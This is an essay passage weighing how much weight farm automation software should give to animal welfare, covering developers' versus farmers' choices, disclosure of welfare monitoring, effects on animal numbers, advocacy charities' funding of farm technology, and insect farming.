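1. Farm software makes many decisions that no person reviews.
2. Those decisions affect animals that can't object or leave.
3. Software that leaves welfare out gives it a weight of zero, which is as much a choice as any other weight.
4. Zero is the wrong weight for an animal that may well be sentient.

If all four are true, software that runs a farm should give welfare some weight.

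The premise about unreviewed decisions is hard to dispute. A controller that adjusts a barn's ventilation once a minute makes over half a million decisions a year. On the pig farm in Yancheng, vets confirm every culling, but nobody confirms each ventilation adjustment. The animals also can't object effectively. Office workers in an overheated building complain until someone fixes it, but when hens pant in an overheated barn, the software responds only if somebody has programmed it to.

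The premise about zero weight applies only to software that acts or recommends, not to a cough detector that just raises an alarm. A farm can also protect welfare through a limit outside the software's objective, such as a cap on stocking density, but the objective still gives no weight to the welfare benefit of space beyond what the cap requires.

Even if we grant all four premises, the argument shows only that somebody has to choose a weight, not that the developer should choose it. The developer has no better claim than a farmer or a voter to decide how many euros an hour of a hen's frustration is worth, and the software can apply a weight that somebody else has chosen.

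### The case for leaving it to people

One argument for leaving the decision to people is that farmers answer for their animals, and whoever takes the blame should have control. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, in *The dangers of AI farming*, propose that decisions now under the farmer's control should stay there. But they also ask who will set the ranges within which AI keeps temperature and humidity. If company bosses set them remotely, the person in the barn doesn't decide much. Many chicken farmers already raise birds that belong to a processing company, on that company's feed and schedule, so leaving decisions to the farmer can mean leaving them to the company.

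Farmers who decide how much weight the software gives to animal welfare also pay for any improvements, so they have a financial reason to set the weight low. A mine owner may know the mine better than any inspector, but few people would let the owner alone decide how much dust the miners should breathe. Farmers' knowledge makes them worth consulting, but their financial interest is a good reason not to let them decide alone.

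Another argument is that societies disagree about animals, so a company that sells the same software in forty countries shouldn't impose its own ethics on all of them. This is a good reason to make the weight given to animal welfare adjustable, but not to set it to zero, because giving welfare no weight is also an ethical position, and it is unpopular in the case of pigs.

Critics of built-in weights also worry that nobody outside the company will see them. That is a real danger, especially with a single comfort score, but the prices and penalties in a profit objective are usually just as hidden. Publishing the weights would address both problems, while removing welfare would simplify the formula but leave it hidden.

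The last argument is that higher costs may move production to less careful farms. Suppose a rule makes life 10 units better for each chicken still raised in the country, but moves some production to foreign farms where each chicken's life is 20 units worse than domestic chickens' lives were before the rule. If 20 percent of production moves, the rule gains 800 units of welfare for every 100 chickens and loses 400. The losses cancel out the gains if a third of production moves. So a rule can still do good overall when some production moves abroad, though a country that borders a cheap exporter could plausibly lose a third. Applying the rule to imports as well, as California does for eggs and pork, avoids much of the problem.

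### Measure, disclose and warn

A middle position is that software should measure welfare, publish the results and warn people, who then decide what to do. Suresh Raja, a professor at Dalhousie University who founded a company that makes pain detectors, told Payne that such a system should support decisions and not make them. Leonie Bossert, an animal and AI ethicist at the University of Vienna, wants a trained vet to follow up each warning.

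Disclosure can backfire if the company controls the detector. Suppose 6,000 hens in a house of 20,000 have a broken keel, the bone that runs along the breast. A detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent flags 4,800 of them, but at 10 percent it flags only 600. If the company has to publish only the number of problems it detects, it can make its record look better by choosing the less sensitive setting, which cuts the published number to one-eighth.

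Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch anticipate this. They want companies to publish what their systems detect and what they do about it, and to answer for problems they detect but don't treat. They would also forbid companies from lowering a detector's sensitivity to reduce false alarms. This rule seems too strict, since staff who find nothing wrong with half the animals a detector flags may stop checking. A minimum sensitivity, tested by outsiders, would stop companies from lowering it too far but still leave some room for adjustment.

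Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. Bossert and her co-authors point out that the main causes of pain on farms, including disease, poor housing and routine procedures, are already well known. For example, a farm doesn't need a camera to know that castrating piglets without pain relief hurts them. *Artificial intelligence and animal farming*, a 2026 scenario that researchers developed with people from the sector, similarly recommends that science policy not rely only on technical solutions such as AI.

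The middle position works well for monitoring but less well for control. Software that adjusts the ventilation every minute can't wait for a person to read a warning, so people have to set the weights in advance. Many will keep the developer's default, in which case the developer has effectively made the decision. A developer could instead ship the software without a default and make each farm enter its own weight for animal welfare. Many farms might enter zero, but there would be a record of who chose it.

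### The case against building these systems at all

Sam Tucker-Davis, an Australian animal advocate, rejects the starting point of all these positions. *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake* (Tucker-Davis, 2025) argues roughly as follows. The software makes intensive farming cheaper by reducing deaths, labour and wasted feed, so the industry expands and becomes harder to replace. Only the largest companies can afford the equipment, so they gain market share and political power, while regulators come to depend on those companies' data. The money and talent spent on the software could have gone to plant-based or cultivated meat instead. These harms outweigh any small improvement in each animal's life.

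Some evidence supports the historical part. *Consolidation and Concentration in Animal Agriculture* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future, reports that the United States now has fewer livestock farms with more animals on each, and that confinement, breeding and other technologies have lowered costs. Li notes in *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* that antibiotics made it possible to keep animals in close quarters. But AI may favour large companies less strongly than older equipment did. Muyuan has opened its language model to other Chinese farmers, who need only a phone to use it.

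Software can also lower animals' average welfare while improving welfare on every farm that uses it. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch argue that farms with stacked cages have the most to gain from automated monitoring, because inspecting the cages by hand is slow and sometimes dangerous. Suppose half of a country's chickens live in cages, with a welfare score of 2, and half in barns, with a score of 6, so the average is 4. If monitoring raises the score in cages to 3 but makes them so profitable that 80 percent of chickens end up in them, the average falls to 3.6.

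### Do efficiency gains increase the number of animals?

Tucker-Davis says that a "conservative analysis" shows a net harm from the growth in animal numbers and the industry's longer life, but gives no figures. The size of the effect depends on how the software saves money, because

number of animals = quantity sold / output per animal.

Some software saves labour or feed without changing what each animal yields. If it cut a farm's cost of raising a chicken by 10 percent, the shop price would fall by at most 5 percent, because the farm's costs make up no more than half of that price. In a 2010 review of American studies, Andreyeva, Long and Brownell found that a 1 percent fall in the price of poultry raises purchases by about 0.68 percent on average. A 5 percent fall would therefore raise sales, and the number of chickens farmed, by about 3.4 percent.

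Software that gets more out of each animal can reduce the number of animals farmed. If each cow gives 10 percent more milk at no extra cost, the farm's cost per litre falls by about 9 percent and the shop price by at most 4.5 percent. Even if demand for milk responded to price as strongly as demand for poultry does, sales would rise by only about 3 percent, so farms would need about 6 percent fewer cows.

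American history fits both cases. The country had more than 25 million dairy cows in the mid-1940s and now has between 9 and 10 million, which together produce nearly twice as much milk. Since 1960, chicken has become much cheaper, the amount each American eats has risen from about 28 pounds a year to about 100, and the number of broilers slaughtered has risen about fivefold. Growth in incomes and population also contributed, as did many people's switch from beef for their health. That switch greatly increased the number of animals, because it takes well over a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one steer.

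Having fewer animals isn't always better for them. The remaining cows carry the lameness and disease that came with breeding for milk.

China's recent figures suggest that lower costs can mostly change who raises the animals, rather than how many are raised. Muyuan's cost per kilogram fell by about 24 percent between 2022 and 2025, and its sales grew by more than a quarter. Over the same period, the number of pigs slaughtered in China rose by less than 3 percent, from about 700 million to 720 million. This is only one company in one country, and without the savings the national total might have fallen. Still, the figures fit consolidation better than rapid growth in total numbers.

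These figures make the entrenchment argument easier to test. If farmed chickens' lives are bad and there are 3.4 percent more of them, total suffering rises unless each life becomes about 3.3 percent less bad. Better disease control could plausibly achieve that. If the software also makes intensive farming last 33 years instead of 30, each life has to become about 12 percent less bad. The argument therefore depends more on how long the software prolongs intensive farming, which nobody has estimated well, than on how much extra meat people buy this year.

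Zachary Brown, in a comment on Tucker-Davis's post, adds that precision farming may help producers of small animals most, because nobody could afford to monitor these animals individually before. Yaman (2025), in *Individuation is a Key Challenge in Animal Welfare Technology*, gives a reason to doubt this for now. He considers it a major obstacle when technology has to deal with each animal separately, rather than with a whole group as ventilation does. Broiler cameras still mostly track flocks. If individual monitoring does become cheap for chickens or fish, Brown's point would matter a great deal, because a shift from beef to chicken adds many more animals than a small fall in the price of either.

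All of this assumes that the animals' lives are worse than no life, which two other commenters question. Aidan Alexander thinks good enough welfare might make farmed animals' lives worth living, and Vasco Grilo estimates that existing reforms bring chickens close to that point. If they are right, having more animals could be good from the animals' own perspective. Tucker-Davis replies that a farm which gave animals enough space and freedom would no longer be a factory farm, and that killing an animal early harms it however well it has lived. The first point doesn't settle much, because software could still improve farms whatever people call them. The second is more substantial, but it applies to every farm that slaughters animals, whether or not it uses software.

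### Charities that pay for farm technology

The dispute sharpened in August 2026, when *Factory Farming 2.0* (Collectively Gary, 2026) attacked animal charities that fund farm technology. The essay starts with Frontier Husbandry, a nonprofit that was hiring staff to run a commercial broiler farm. The nonprofit would buy day-old chicks, keep them for six weeks and sell them for slaughter, while donors paid for experiments that a normal producer wouldn't risk. The essay also criticizes a venture studio that builds animal welfare companies, and a fund that has invested in monitoring software whose makers promise producers lower mortality and lower labour costs.

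Tucker-Davis founded Collectively Gary, according to Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026), an open letter he signed. The essay and his earlier post are therefore closer to one critic's developing argument than to two independent arguments.

Recent donations have made the question urgent. Bollard (2026), in *The AI Windfall*, writes that people newly rich from AI have already given tens of millions of dollars this year to help factory-farmed animals. Collectively Gary proposes that donors ask whether a project makes industries that exploit animals more or less durable, regardless of whether it reduces suffering within them. It argues that donors favour technology startups over campaigners, and cites a survey in which 36 percent of animal groups had less than $100,000 a year. That figure doesn't support its further claim that "most" of the movement runs on almost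 nothing.

The groups that work with industry have a serious reply. The Shrimp Welfare Project wants to influence AI-run indoor shrimp farms while there are still few of them. These farms could replace today's ponds, and the group called them "Factory Farming 2.0" before its critics did. It plans to find measures of shrimps' welfare that a farm can't improve at the shrimps' expense, and to persuade at least one indoor farm to optimize for them. Aaron Boddy, its co-founder, said in *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy* that more intensive farming "just seems unavoidable", but that individual monitoring might improve shrimps' lives.

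Collectively Gary calls that belief false. Yet when a commenter made a similar point in 2025, Tucker-Davis agreed that precision farming's arrival was "likely, if not inevitable" and that ignoring it would be a mistake. He disagrees with Boddy mainly about how to respond. Boddy wants to work with the farms, while Tucker-Davis wants advocates to slow the technology down through regulation, lawsuits and public campaigns, without collaborating with the industry.

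The Shrimp Welfare Project's older work is better evidence for cooperation than its plans for AI. In India, it removes toxic sludge from shrimp ponds for about $90 an acre, on condition that the farmer stocks fewer shrimps. By early 2025 it had cleaned 100 acres, which normally hold about 30 million shrimps a year across three crops. The condition stops the farmer from using the cleaner water to keep more animals, as the optimizer did in the earlier example when software improved the air. A charity that funds barn software could likewise require a density limit.

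The sludge programme might still fail Collectively Gary's durability test, since healthier ponds could keep farmers in business longer. That seems to be a flaw in the test, because a change that halved the suffering of the roughly 440 billion shrimps farmed each year would fail if it kept the industry going a month longer. Durability is worth including in the calculation, but a donor who cares about suffering can't use it alone.

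There is also a good case for an experimental farm like Frontier Husbandry's. Trials of whether farm AI improves welfare on commercial farms are still scarce. A charity could run them, publish the failures, and try changes that cost money, such as leaving part of the barn empty. This case holds only if the farm does test such changes. If it develops only technology that pays for itself, donors will be funding research that the industry already has reason to do.

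Supporters of the technology also think the alternatives are unrealistic. *How to be a techno optimist for animals* argues that neither an end to meat-eating nor a return to small family farms is likely to become the global norm. But some supporters' aims are what the critics fear. Innovate Animal Ag's *Our Vision* describes a world in which technology has solved the worst welfare problems and so restored consumers' trust in animal agriculture. That trust is deserved if the problems are solved, but if the barns are only better monitored, the technology becomes what Jeff Sebo, speaking to Payne, called a way to "humanewash" the system.

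Tucker-Davis supports reforms that make intensive farming less profitable, such as ending cages, and opposes those that make it more profitable. By his own standard, he should oppose a cough detector but support a welfare term that lowers the density from 12.5 to 8 animals per square metre, because that term cuts the farm's profit by 13 percent. The entrenchment argument is therefore an objection to making farms more efficient, not to including welfare in an optimizer that a farm will use anyway.

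His practical proposals also overlap with the middle position. He would ban fully automated farms with no people on site and require public access to welfare data. Another commenter, Benny Smith, wonders whether automation will make undercover investigations harder, since a barn with no workers has nobody to film what happens. Public data could partly make up for that. A general ban on AI in farming would be harder to write because, as Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch point out, it would need a legal definition separating AI from ordinary farm computers, which will increasingly have AI built in.

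### The relation between farmer and animal

Werkheiser raises a different worry, that farmers will lose the particular relationships of care they have with their animals. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch similarly argue that to care for an animal, a person has to get to know it and become sensitive to its needs. In their view, care is a relation between two sentient beings, so a machine can only imitate it.

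A utilitarian would reply that care is valuable for its results. If a camera finds the sore foot sooner and somebody treats it, the cow is better off no matter who noticed it. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch accept that the disagreement is deep. Someone who values care in itself will think the cow has lost something even if she gets the same treatment.

The objection is strongest on small dairy farms and weakest in the large pig and poultry barns that buy most of this technology. A farmer who spends eight hours a day with 60 cows has eight minutes for each and probably knows them all. A worker with 3,000 pigs has less than ten seconds for each in the same time. If software cuts labour by 30 percent, that falls to under seven seconds, which is worse, but there was little relationship to lose.

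The objection also has a practical version, which a utilitarian should accept. A stockman who no longer walks the barn may lose the skill of noticing that something is wrong and come to see the animals as readings on a screen. That would matter most when the software fails.

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch don't think AI has to have this effect. They imagine a sanctuary where cameras watch for bullying and illness, software adjusts each animal's food, and AI helps the caretakers but never replaces them. They see almost nothing wrong with this, because the sanctuary has no commercial goal. A farm could also use the software to help its workers care for the animals, but it probably won't if it bought the software to cut its wage bill.

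### When the animals are insects

The argument from unreviewed decisions is stronger for insects. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe the X1, an insect farm in a shipping container made by the British startup Better Origin. The farmer tips in food waste, AI controls feeding, growth and harvesting, and engineers fix problems remotely, so nobody needs to know anything about the animals. A tonne of larvae, at 0.15 grams each, is about 6.7 million animals, and looking at each one for a second would take a person 77 days without sleep.

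A weight of zero is less clearly wrong for larvae than for pigs. Nearly everyone believes that a pig's welfare matters. Zero could turn out to be correct for larvae, though nobody knows enough to assume so. Somebody still has to choose how to act under that uncertainty, and an insect farmer is poorly placed to do it alone. A dairy farmer can tell a vet things about a cow that no camera has recorded, but an insect farmer, who knows what makes larvae grow, has no special knowledge of whether they feel. This is a reason to let a public body decide, such as the citizens' panel that Birch proposes, rather than the farmer or the vendor.

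Disclosure would also achieve less. An insect farm could publish its temperatures, densities and deaths, but not how its larvae feel. Shoppers who never see the larvae are unlikely to put much pressure on a company that makes fish feed. The owner of a container like the X1 may also be miles away when it sends a warning, so the software needs permission to cool the larvae by itself.

The entrenchment argument is probably strongest for insect farming. Pig farming will survive with or without AI, but several large insect companies have failed, and the rest need to cut costs. Cheap automation could decide whether the industry grows at all. Tucker-Davis adds that insect feed could make other animal farming easier to expand. An advocate who thinks larvae may suffer therefore has more reason to oppose efficient software for insect farms than for pig farms, and a better chance of making a difference.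 Someone who thinks larvae almost certainly feel nothing may see the same software as a good way to turn waste into feed, and perhaps to spare some of the wild fish that now become fishmeal.

The relational objection hardly applies to larvae. No farmer knows a larva individually, so there is no such relationship for automation to end. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch hold that care requires two sentient beings. Larvae may not be sentient, so a person may not be able to care for one in their sense, though that person could still check that its container isn't overheating.
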